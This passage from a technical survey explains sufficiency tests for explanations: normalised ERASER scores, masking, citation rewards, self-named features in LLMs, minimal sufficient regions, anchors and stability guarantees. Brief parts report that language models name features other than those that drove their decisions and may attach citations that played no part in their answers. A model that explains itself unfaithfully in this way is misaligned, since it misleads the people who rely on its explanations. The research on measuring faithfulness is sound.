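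Their correction measures every rationale against the model's output on an empty input. They call the drop from the full text to the empty one the null difference:

null difference = max(0, m(x) − m(empty text))

They rescale sufficiency so that an empty rationale scores 0 and a rationale with no drop scores 1. Their formula simplifies to

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (drop on the rationale alone) / (null difference)

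Normalised comprehensiveness is the ordinary comprehensiveness divided by the null difference. They limit both results to the range from 0 to 1. The review with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30 shows how much depends on the empty text:

| Confidence on an empty text | Null difference | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1 (from 1.5) |
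| 0.86 | 0.04 | 0 (from −0.25) | 1 (from 15) |

A drop of 0.05 in the model's confidence is small if an empty text would lower it by 0.70, but if an empty text would lower it by only 0.04, the rationale is worse than no rationale at all. When the model is at least as confident on the empty text as on the full one, the null difference is zero and the formula is undefined. A very small null difference also makes the scores unstable, as the last row shows.

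After the correction, the rationales for harmless WikiAttack comments scored barely above an empty text. Carton and colleagues also found that, before the correction, human rationales on five of six datasets were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four models, than for logistic regression or a random forest. Even for a single model, the scores kept changing during training after its accuracy had leveled off. Carton and colleagues therefore warn against comparing sufficiency between models.

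Some human rationales were insufficient because annotators left out needed words. One example was about whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotators omitted the album's title, and the rationale's sufficiency was 0.005. A lower probability did not always reduce accuracy. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, average sufficiency was 0.85, but RoBERTa classified more examples correctly from the rationales than from the full texts. On e-SNLI, where average sufficiency was 0.77, RoBERTa's accuracy fell substantially with only the rationales as input.

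Carton and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on rationales alone. On four of the six datasets, most clearly e-SNLI, it classified rationales more accurately than a model trained on full texts. They call this a hopeful sign for training models on human explanations, but part of the gain may come from the annotation rules. According to DeYoung and colleagues, e-SNLI annotators had to mark words in the first sentence if the second followed from it, and in both if the two contradicted each other. If the pair was neutral, they could mark words only in the second. A network trained on these rationales could recognise many neutral pairs from the missing first sentence, without understanding either sentence.

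A rationale that contains the whole text always has perfect sufficiency, so Carton and colleagues also remove random parts of each rationale, in steps of 5%, and plot sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If sufficiency falls slowly, the rationale contains irrelevant or redundant words. Comprehensiveness helps to tell these apart, because it falls quickly when the removed words were predictive by themselves and slowly when they were not. By this method, they found the rationales for film reviews highly redundant. The curves are not always easy to interpret. In their key, Carton and colleagues describe a rationale with two fast-falling curves as brief, but in their discussion they call FEVER's rationales, which have that pattern, irrelevant.

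### Deleting words, masking them, and long outputs

A tester can delete words from a text, but not pixels from an image. Carton and colleagues delete every token outside the rationale, which can create a new meaning by joining words that were apart in the original. If the text is "The acting was not bad and the ending was good" and the rationale is "not" and "good", the model's input becomes "not good".

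Masking replaces the removed words with a stand-in, so the remaining words keep their positions. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses a token that the model reserves for hidden words. Sridhar and colleagues used a made-up string when they tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on medical questions. Masking avoids the "not good" reading, but the model receives a text made mostly of placeholders. Hase and colleagues trained on masked copies because this kind of input is unfamiliar to a model.

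Both methods break the grammar of the input. In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man who sits on a couch and the second says he is "laying down" on it. People marked "sits" and "laying", which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. The model's sufficiency score was 0.002 on Carton and colleagues' scale. They attribute this to the model not having learned the rule they expected, but a model trained on whole sentences may also handle a two-word input badly, and the score is consistent with both explanations. Keeping whole sentences avoids the problem but makes the rationale coarser.

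A language model that writes a paragraph has no single class score, so the tester can instead fix the text that the model wrote and compute its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.005. If keeping only the rationale lowers each token's probability to 0.8, the probability of the response falls to 0.000014. Subtracting the second probability from the first, as in ERASER, gives about 0.005, which makes the rationale look nearly perfect even though the response has become about 360 times less likely. The difference between the natural logarithms is 5.9, which shows the loss clearly.

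*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates token scores for a fixed response on six language models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) works with models that return only text. It gives the model the selected sentences, lets it write a new answer, and measures how well this answer preserves the original. One of its measures uses a separate model to judge whether one answer entails the other, and another compares their numerical representations for similarity. The similarity measure favoured methods that picked sentences sharing words with the answer, so a good score can partly reflect shared vocabulary.

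Researchers also apply the idea to a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls the reasoning sufficient if an outside model, given that reasoning, has little uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy. In a check on two models, this score ranked them in the expected order, while one of the paper's necessity scores reversed it. Low entropy alone doesn't show that the outside model reached the same answer as the original model, though, because it can be certain of a different one.

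### Features that language models name themselves

Language models can also explain their decisions in words, without a saliency method. In September 2026, Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested such explanations by having a model match invented clients to financial advisers. The model received descriptions of 13 advisers and a client profile with 18 fields, such as age, assets and financial goals. It was told to name three fields and to consider whether each one would determine the outcome if it were the only one known.

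Pawar and colleagues had the models choose from a fixed list of field names because free wording would have made the answers hard to test. When they repeated the same question, 93% of the three positions changed between runs if the models described the fields in their own words, compared with 24% if they used the list.

The model received each altered profile three times, with the adviser descriptions left in place. A field's sufficiency score is the share of valid replies that still name the original adviser when the other 17 fields are unknown, so two out of three valid replies give 0.67. Its necessity score is the share that name a different adviser when only that field changes.

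The other task was to rate the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky segments from eight categories, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data. To test a category for sufficiency, they kept only the ordinary request and the segment from that category. This version of the test is strict, because even a move from 4 to 3 counted as a change in the rating.

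The eight model configurations cover five models: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4, which was run at four levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average rank correlation between the order in which a model named its three features and the order of their measured scores. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same.

| Model | Advisers, sufficiency | Advisers, necessity | Prompt risk, sufficiency | Prompt risk, necessity |
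|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.169 | 0.181 | 0.603 | 0.479 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.273 | 0.571 | 0.698 | 0.573 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.265 | 0.153 | 0.354 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.288 | 0.194 | 0.524 | 0.414 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.515 | 0.428 | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.450 | 0.452 | 0.637 | 0.475 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.498 | 0.353 | 0.480 | 0.356 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.373 | 0.462 | 0.755 | 0.711 |
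| Average | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.580 | 0.431 |

All the correlations are positive, but most are modest, and no model is best in every column.

Pawar and colleagues also tested whether the models had left out stronger features. In the adviser task, some unnamed field beat the weakest of the three named ones in 58.1% of responses on sufficiency and 57.6% on necessity. In the risk task, the figures were lower, at 8.9% and 25.8%, partly because a prompt had at most four risky segments to choose from. The adviser comparison is strict because it sets the best of 15 unnamed fields against the worst of three named ones. A model that named three of the 18 fields at random would pick the top three once in 816 tries on average, if no scores were tied. The models therefore did much better than chance, but a user can't assume that the named fields are the strongest.

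GPT-5.4 chose features better when it reasoned more. The share of adviser responses with a more sufficient unnamed field fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% as reasoning effort increased. In the risk task, it fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the named features didn't improve as steadily.

The factors the models mentioned most often were also not always the ones that most affected their decisions. In the risk task, they named jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules) most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice scored higher on both measures. In a small trial with 40 prompts, GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked all the risk categories, and its third-ranked category had an average sufficiency of 0.030, compared with 0.389 for its fourth.

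In the adviser task, the best unnamed field had an average sufficiency of 0.492, higher than any of the three named positions. But when Pawar and colleagues averaged the scores of several fields, the named and unnamed groups were close. For three fields, the averages were 0.264 for the named fields and 0.261 for the strongest unnamed fields. For two, they were 0.323 for the named and 0.345 for the unnamed.

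These averages don't show whether the named fields are sufficient together. A client's age and assets might lead the model to the original adviser only in combination, like the two inputs of the min model, and each would then score low alone. Keeping all three named fields and masking the other 15 would test the model's explanation. The scores also lack a correction, like that of Carton and colleagues, for the model's output when every field is unknown. The model may pick one of the 13 advisers by default in that case, and any field would then look sufficient for clients matched to that adviser.

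The study is also limited by its synthetic clients and prompts. Pawar and colleagues can't release the exact records, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same data. However, the method works on any model that answers questions, because it needs no access to probabilities or internal activations.

*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) applies the ERASER scores to the passages that models cite as evidence when a task is in one language and the explanation is in English. According to the paper, if sufficiency improves while comprehensiveness falls, the model may be citing something like a summary of the text, which preserves the answer but is not what the model relied on.

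### Citations scored by the context they keep

Sufficiency can also serve as a training signal. Many assistants answer questions about long documents and cite the sentences that support each statement. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model's own probabilities to judge these citations, so this step needs no human labels.

Let C be all the sentences in the document, E the cited ones and r the statement. Their two scores are

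Prob-Hold = log p(r given E) − log p(r given C)

Prob-Drop = log p(r given C) − log p(r given C without E)

Prob-Hold measures sufficiency, and a value near zero or above means that the cited sentences alone make the statement as likely as the whole document does. Prob-Drop measures necessity. Chuang and colleagues add them, and the term for the full document cancels:

reward = log p(r given E) − log p(r given C without E)

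The user's question and the model's earlier statements stay in the input throughout.

Suppose sentences 1 and 2 of a document state the same fact and sentence 3 is about something else. The log probability of the model's statement is −10 if at least one of the first two sentences is in the model's context, and −25 if neither is.

| Cited sentences | Prob-Hold | Prob-Drop | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
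| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Sentence 1 is enough to support the statement, but the reward is higher for citing both copies of the fact. Adding the irrelevant sentence 3 does not lower the reward, so in this example citing the entire document gets the highest reward, much as Fake-CAM did well by keeping nearly the whole picture. Chuang and colleagues therefore reject any citation of more than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence.

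The experiment used LongCite-8B, a language model already trained to cite. For each statement, the model generated ten citations, about five of them distinct on average, and the software kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4o then judged whether the cited sentences supported the statement and whether each one was relevant, and these judgments were combined into an F1 score. The table compares ways of choosing the citation on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several documents.

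| Rule for choosing a citation | F1 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No choice, the model's own citation | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Longest citation | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Highest Prob-Drop | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Highest Prob-Hold | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| Highest sum of both | 68.8 | 93.4 |

Sufficiency alone did slightly better than necessity alone, and the sum of the two did best. Longer citations don't explain the gain. With a cap of 256 tokens, the average length was 84.5, about the same as at the start, and F1 was still 66.4.

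Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the chosen citations, so that it wouldn't need ten attempts each time. Across five datasets, average F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, to 77.9 with training alone and to 79.1 with both. Answer accuracy hardly changed.

The chosen citations tended to be a little longer than the rejected ones, so a model could learn to cite more instead of citing better. Adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched was meant to prevent this. After training, F1 on HotpotQA was 71.5 with this step and 60.5 without it, which was below the starting point. Without it, the average citation also grew to 152.9 tokens. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 also made citations much longer (195.2 tokens) and lowered F1 to 64.4.

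The reward measures whether the cited sentences change the model's probabilities, while in the evaluation GPT-4o judges whether they support the statement. The higher F1 therefore shows that the citations became better evidence for a reader, but not directly that the model relied on them.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a plausible citation that had no effect on the answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) also distinguishes a correct citation from one that the model used. A kept-context score can miss this difference. If the model knows a fact well, its statement may have a log probability of −10 whatever the document contains, so Prob-Hold is 0 for every citation, even an irrelevant one. The null difference of Carton and colleagues would show the problem, because the statement would be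 just as likely with no document. Earlier statements in the answer can have the same effect on Prob-Hold if they already contain the fact.

More recent training methods check whether the cited content is enough to answer the question, rather than whether it supports a statement. *REFACT* (2026) trains models to restate and cite facts while they reason, and uses this check as one of its rewards. Adding the reward gave the best average results for both models trained, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The reward tests sufficiency, but it doesn't measure whether the model's own answer depended on the cited facts.

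"Sufficient" can also mean sufficient for a reader, rather than for the model. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) trains models on annotated examples of short citations. It scores the models' citations by their overlap with the annotators' choices and by GPT-4o's ratings, without removing any context.

Rewards for citations don't always improve a model's answers. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains a model to write long research reports, continued one training run with a citation reward and another without it. The run with the reward scored an average of 60.6 over four benchmarks, and the run without it scored 61.2.

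## Can a set of features be shown to be sufficient, and is there only one?

The tests described so far take a saliency map as given and score it. A researcher can also search for a set of features that keeps the model's output and offer that set as the explanation. The set automatically passes the sufficiency test, at least with the baseline used in the search. It may fail with a different baseline, and other sets may also pass.

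### Searching for the smallest region

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, look for a "smallest sufficient region", which alone allows a confident classification, and a "smallest destroying region", whose removal prevents one. In their example photograph of seals, the sufficient region shows one seal and includes part of a face with whiskers. The classifier is over 90% confident that this fragment shows a seal, though Dabkowski and Gal say even a person would find it hard to recognise. The destroying region is much larger because it has to remove the evidence from all the seals.

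A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible regions, so nobody can try them all. Dabkowski and Gal instead treat the mask as a set of adjustable numbers and minimise

loss = 10 × roughness + 0.001 × size − log(p_kept) + 5 × (p_rest)^0.3

where p_kept is the model's confidence given only the masked-in region and p_rest is its confidence given everything else. The roughness term matters because an unconstrained search can find a mask with tiny, almost invisible variations that changes the prediction by itself. One such mask stopped a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. The weight on size looks like a misprint. If size is the mask's average value, as they define it, keeping the whole picture costs only 0.001, and the search would have little reason to find a small region.

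Searching separately for each picture is slow, so they trained a second network to produce the mask in one step. On their crop-based metric, where lower is better, this network scored 0.318 on ImageNet with GoogLeNet as the classifier, compared with 0.284 for boxes drawn by people and 1.366 for the whole picture. A fixed box covering the central half of every picture scored 0.645. The metric adds the logarithm of the box's area, so this score implies that GoogLeNet did slightly better on the central half than on the full picture.

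Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object to adding up terms in this way. Confidence, size and smoothness have no common unit, so different weights produce different masks, with no reason to prefer one. Instead, for each share of the picture, they search for the smooth mask of that size that gives the highest class score when the rest of the picture is blurred. The explanation, which they call an extremal perturbation, is the smallest of these masks that scores at least as high as the full picture. For a photograph of a porcupine, the best mask covering about 15% of the picture scored higher than the full picture.

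Fong and colleagues also conclude that no smaller mask would have been enough. This is true only if their search found the best mask at every size, which gradient descent can't guarantee. They also tried only smooth masks, at six sizes from 5% to 80% of the image. If a 20% mask is enough and a 10% mask is not, the smallest sufficient smooth mask could be any size between them, and a sufficient set of scattered pixels could be smaller still.

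They also found that, for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score rises steadily as the mask grows. This check covers only sizes below the sufficient one. If it used the same six sizes, any image for which a 10% mask was enough passed automatically, because there were no two sizes to compare. The check also compares the best mask of each size, so it doesn't show how adding arbitrary pixels to a sufficient region affects the score.

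### One baseline or every possible value

Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 is 1 and x3 is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. For an input with x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, a tester who keeps x1 and sets x3 to a baseline of 0 still gets 1, so x1 passes the test. But x1 passes only because the baseline is 0, and if x3 were set to 1, the output would be 0.

The problem is worse for an input where x1 and x3 are both 1. The model outputs 0, but keeping only x1 gives 1, and restoring x3 returns it to 0. A tester who explains class 1 for this input would find x1 sufficient for a prediction the model did not make.

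A stricter definition requires the kept features to determine the prediction whatever values the others take. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* traces this idea to work on classifiers that logical formulas can represent, where a "prime implicant" is a minimal set of features that makes all the others irrelevant to the prediction. For the formula "x1 and not x3", that set is x1 and x3. Proving this kind of sufficiency for a large neural network is usually impractical.

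Anchors, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed in 2018, are a compromise. An anchor is a rule about a few features, such as "x1 = 1", that keeps the prediction with high probability when the other features vary. Its precision is

precision = P(the model gives the same prediction as for x, given that the rule holds)

The method estimates a rule's precision by sampling inputs that satisfy the rule, and accepts the rule if its precision reaches a chosen threshold. The table uses a threshold of 0.95 for the input with x1 = 1 and x3 = 0.

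| How the tester fills x3 | Result of keeping x1 | Is x1 sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | output 1 | yes |
| Samples where x3 is 1 in 3% of cases | precision 0.97 | yes |
| Samples where x3 is 1 in 20% of cases | precision 0.80 | no |
| Every possible value | output 0 when x3 = 1 | no |

The model is the same in all four rows, so an anchor depends on the distribution that supplies the samples, much as a sufficiency test depends on the baseline. But unlike a highlighted region, which explains only one picture, an anchor is a rule that applies to every input that satisfies it.

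### Guarantees when features come back

A narrower requirement is that the prediction stays the same when the tester restores some of the removed features to their original values. An ordinary sufficiency test doesn't check this, because it runs the model only on the kept features and on the full input. Suppose x1 means that a loan applicant has a high income, x3 that they missed a payment, and x4 that they have since settled it. A lender's model approves applicants with a high income who have either no missed payment or a settled one. It approves an applicant with all three features, and it still approves when x1 is kept and the others are set to 0. If the tester then restores x3 but not x4, the model refuses.

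Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, show a similar reversal in a vision transformer. The model labels a picture "goldfish", and keeps that label when given only the 25% of the picture that a saliency method ranked highest. Adding one more patch of 28 by 28 pixels changes the label to "axolotl". They call an explanation stable if no set of added features changes the prediction. With k of n features kept, there are 2^(n−k) sets to check. Their pictures have 64 patches, so keeping 16 leaves 2^48 sets, or about 281 trillion. A map that marks everything is trivially stable, as they point out, so stability needs a limit on size, as sufficiency does.

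They therefore prove a weaker property for a modified model. Their method, Multiplicative Smoothing, makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a copy with probability λ, and averages the original classifier's outputs over the copies. Adding one feature to the explanation affects only the copies that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. Each class probability can therefore change by at most λ. The gap between the two most likely classes shrinks by at most 2λ for each added feature, so the label is safe for up to

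r = (p_first − p_second) / (2λ)

added features, where both probabilities come from the smoothed model on the kept features. If they are 0.80 and 0.10 and λ is 1/4, r is 1.4, which guarantees the label against any one added patch. With λ = 1/8 and the same probabilities, r is 2.8, which covers any two.

But the probabilities would not stay the same. With 16 patches kept and λ = 1/4, the classifier receives only four of them at a time on average. Smoothing lowered accuracy in the experiments, most for ResNet-50. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed model, so it is useful only to someone willing to deploy that model. Xue and colleagues needed 64 runs of the classifier for each smoothed prediction. When they searched for harmful additions on 250 pictures, the explanations often still held after additions of up to half the input, far more than the formula guaranteed. But a failed search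 doesn't prove that no harmful addition exists.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the requirement that every addition be safe. They define the stability rate as the share of all additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged, and estimate it by sampling additions at random. This works on the original model. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, the tester needs at least

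N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples, whatever the size of the input. For ε = δ = 0.05, N is 738. A cheaper version applies when every sampled addition preserves the prediction. After 59 successes in a row, the tester can state with 95% confidence that at most 5% of additions change it.

Jin and colleagues present the version that needs less computation as a certificate of "hard" stability, which they define as no addition changing the prediction, but their theorem allows some additions to change it. In their experiments a picture has 196 patches and the explanation keeps 49, which leaves 147 to add. There are 529,544 ways of adding up to three. Suppose one particular patch always flips the label. It appears in only 2% of these additions, so 59 random samples would miss it about 30% of the time, and the certificate would still be correct under the theorem. In one of their own examples, a set of patches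 that kept the label "loggerhead sea turtle" gave "coral reef" after three more were added.

Their stability rate also compares predictions only with the model's prediction on the kept features, which may differ from its prediction on the full input. An empty map could score very well, because adding a few patches to a blank picture may not change the model's output. The tester therefore needs to check sufficiency before stability. On image models, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient-based methods, and all of them were more stable than randomly chosen patches. On RoBERTa, a language model, the methods were hard to tell apart by stability.

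### More than one sufficient set

None of these guarantees implies that a sufficient set is unique. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) describes a patient whose road accident causes both a catastrophic head injury and a ruptured aorta, either of which would have been fatal. Philosophers of causation call such an outcome over-determined. The output of the max model can be over-determined in the same way, and so can the label a classifier gives to a photograph of several seals.

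In 2019, Brandon Carter and colleagues proposed a way of finding several sets for one input, which they called sufficient input subsets:

1. Start from the full input and repeatedly remove the feature whose removal leaves the class score highest, until none are left.
2. Restore the features in reverse order until the score reaches a chosen threshold. The restored features are one sufficient subset.
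3. Remove that subset from the input permanently and repeat the search on the remaining features. Stop when they can no longer reach the threshold.

In the earlier example, "(A and B) or (C and D)" with all four conditions true, the procedure removes A, B, C and D in that order if it breaks ties alphabetically. Restoring D alone leaves the statement false, and restoring C as well makes it true, so the first subset is C and D. The next search, without C and D, finds A and B, which leaves no conditions to search.

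The procedure only finds subsets that share no features, so it can miss some sufficient ones. For "(A and B) or (A and C)", it finds A and C, removes both, and stops, although A and B would also have been enough. The number of subsets it finds is therefore a lower bound on how many exist. The procedure is also slow. One pass over a picture with 1,024 pixels takes 524,800 runs of the model, and one over a 224 by 224 picture would take more than a billion.

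*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) introduces a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS, and applies it to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the networks made confident predictions with 95% of each image masked, though people could not make out any meaningful features in the remaining 5%, about 51 of 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet, pixels near the border were enough for both training and testing. The paper calls this overinterpretation, meaning that a model is confident without evidence a person would recognise. Unlike in adversarial examples, the remaining pixels keep their original values. The paper argues that these patterns produce high test accuracy because they are real regularities of the benchmarks, but that a model relying on them may fail elsewhere. Averaging several models and randomly dropping inputs during training each reduced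 overinterpretation.

The ImageNet result is the stronger evidence for that argument because it includes training on the selected pixels. The confidence on 51 pixels alone is harder to interpret, because there are more than 10^80 ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024 and the search looks for one that keeps the class score high. Gupta and colleagues found masks that raised a network's confidence in "frog" on a photograph of a bird, so a successful search does not show that the model relied on those pixels when it classified the full picture. The CIFAR-10 result does show that a sufficient set does not have to look like an object. The smooth regions that Dabkowski and Gal or Fong and colleagues find look sensible partly because their searches exclude scattered pixels.

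A saliency map that shows only one of several sufficient sets can be correct and still score badly. If any one of three seals is enough to keep the model's output, a map that marks one seal passes a sufficiency test but fails a necessity test and overlaps poorly with boxes that people drew around all three. The low scores count against the claim that the map shows everything the model could use, but not against the claim that the marked seal is enough. Two maps that highlight different seals may both be right, which a tester can check by running the model on each region alone.

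Ordering scores can penalise a map for giving equal scores to features that play identical roles. In "(A and B) or (C and D)", the four conditions play identical roles, so a fair map scores them equally. Restoring them in score order, with ties broken at random, makes the statement true after 2.67 steps on average. A map that puts A and B first needs only two steps, so it gets a better sufficiency score even though C and D matter just as much.

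Yaacov and colleagues explain predictions about business processes with the degree of responsibility, a measure that gives credit to every alternative. A feature's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of changes that reverses the outcome and in which the change to that feature is necessary. Reversing "(A and B) or (C and D)" takes two changes, such as A and C, so each condition has a responsibility of 1/2, whereas removing conditions one at a time gives each a score of 0.

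### Sets that are both sufficient and necessary

Another response is to look for a set that covers the alternatives. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* replaces removed features with draws from a reference distribution and averages the outputs. It then measures two gaps for a set S:

sufficiency gap = distance between the output on the full input and the average output with S kept

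necessity gap = distance between the average output with S removed and the average output with everything removed

Smaller is better for both. This is a stricter kind of necessity than in most removal tests, because the output has to fall all the way to its uninformed level. The combined objective is

α × sufficiency gap + (1 − α) × necessity gap

for sets of at most a chosen size, where α runs from 0 (only necessity counts) to 1 (only sufficiency counts). With a baseline of 0 and α = 1/2, the four conditions give these results:

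| Set S | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper proves that if a sufficient set and a necessary set both keep their property when features are added, and both gaps are small, then the two sets overlap and there is a set with both properties. That set is at least as large as the larger of the two, but smaller than the sum of their sizes. Here both sets have two features, so the theorem predicts a set of two or three features with both properties, and the smallest such set has three.

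The paper tested this on a public collection of brain scans, with a classifier trained to detect bleeding. The sufficient sets highlighted one or two of the bleeds in a scan, but never all of them. The necessary sets covered at least part of every bleed, and sometimes covered every bleed completely. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set might think the model had missed the other bleeds, when it could have used any of them.

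A second experiment used a classifier for smiles in photographs of celebrities. The sufficient set was the smiling mouth. The researchers then kept everything except the mouth and had a generative model fill the gap. The generative model drew a smile each time, and the classifier's prediction stayed the same. They conclude that the rest of the face contains important features. But the generative model may have based the smile on the cheeks and eyes, so the classifier could still be using only the mouth. The same problem arose with the two features that are always equal in the data.

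Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, move from one input to a whole region of inputs. They look for an input region A and an output region B, such as "confidence above 0.8", so that inputs inside A give outputs in B and inputs outside A do not. Their score multiplies two shares:

score = (share of inputs in A with output in B) × (share of inputs outside A with output outside B)

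For "x1 and not x3", suppose that x3 is 1 in 20% of cases, whatever x1 is. The region "x1 = 1" scores 0.8, because 20% of the inputs in it have x3 = 1 and so give 0. Adding the condition x3 = 0 raises the score to 1.

A region can also hold several sufficient sets at once. Chen and colleagues describe the region's boundary with a quadratic formula, which may multiply pairs of features. If the conditions A, B, C and D take the values 0 and 1, the region AB + CD ≥ 1 contains exactly the inputs for which "(A and B) or (C and D)" is true, and no single list of features can describe that region.

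On four tabular datasets, their method had the highest score among 18 methods. On a dataset about borrowers who fall seriously behind on payments, it scored 0.982 on unseen cases, and the runner-up scored 0.881. On another about credit risk in Germany, it led by only 0.750 to 0.720, with standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.034. The comparison favours the new method because that method optimises a smooth version of the same score. Six of its rivals select features instead of regions, so Chen and colleagues had to convert those selections into box-shaped regions before scoring them.

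## Do the tests tell good saliency maps from bad ones?

Sufficiency scores rank saliency methods, but researchers need evidence that the ranking is right. Nobody knows how much each pixel contributed to a large network's output, so researchers can't compare the scores with the truth. They have instead checked whether a measure ranks methods the same way from one picture to the next, whether it scores real maps better than random ones, and whether it gives the right answer in artificial cases where the answer is known.

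### Consistent rankings across pictures

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a method from psychological testing that checks whether raters agree. They treated each picture as a rater that ranks the saliency methods. A measure whose rankings change at random from picture to picture can't be valid, but agreement doesn't prove that a measure is valid, since all the raters could be wrong in the same way. Shanklin and colleagues add that a reliable measure can still test the wrong requirement.

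Tomsett and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared absolute gradients, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a method that gives only positive scores) and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP. They added an edge detector, which marks outlines in the picture without using the network at all. On all 10,000 test pictures, they removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting from the top of the ranking (MoRF) or the bottom (LeRF). They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

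α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Measure and replacement | α, 20 pixels removed | α, 100 pixels removed |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF, mean colour | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| MoRF, random colours | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| LeRF, mean colour | 0.05 | 0.24 |
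| LeRF, random colours | 0.13 | 0.28 |

These values are low, but the 0.65 limit is demanding. Suppose a measure compares two methods and puts the same one first on 90% of a large set of pictures. Two randomly chosen pictures then disagree 18% of the time, against 50% by chance, so α is 0.64. An α of 0.28 would mean that the measure puts the same method first on about 76% of the pictures. A low α is a good reason to distrust the ranking on a single picture, but an average over thousands of pictures can still be stable. The rankings may also differ because a method explains some pictures better than others, which α can't separate from noise.

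The LeRF results have a more serious problem, because an edge detector, which ignores the network, beat real saliency methods, much as Fake-CAM did on Average Drop. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition came out best and gradient times input came last, roughly the reverse of the MoRF ranking. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of one colour, and replacing these with the mean colour removes little information. However, at least 90% of each picture stayed visible, so the experiment tested which pixels can be removed with little effect on the output, not whether a few pixels are enough to preserve it.

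Gradient times input and DeepSHAP did worse than a random order on LeRF. Both give negative scores, and the tester removed the most negative pixels first, which should raise the network's confidence in the class. But that confidence was already above 99% on 59% of the pictures, so it had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 pictures where it was 80% or less, both methods beat the random order.

The MoRF and LeRF scores of individual pictures were positively correlated for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. Both scores measure the average fall in confidence, and a large fall is good under MoRF but bad under LeRF. So the pictures on which DeepSHAP did well in one test tended to be those on which it did badly in the other. Some pictures are probably easier to disrupt, whichever pixels the tester removes.

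The experiment used one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that measures can be unreliable, not proof that they always are. Later work adopted their check. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) combines α with correlations between measures to find redundant ones, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) changes how the network is trained to make the rankings more consistent.

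### Real scores against random ones

For text, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, asked how often a measure rates the more faithful of two explanations as better, which they call its diagnosticity. They paired scores from a real saliency method, which are presumably more faithful, with random scores for the same text. They drew 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news) and for two classifiers, the language model BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN).

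| Measure | BERT | CNN | Average runs of the model per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation between scores and output as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation between scores and output as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
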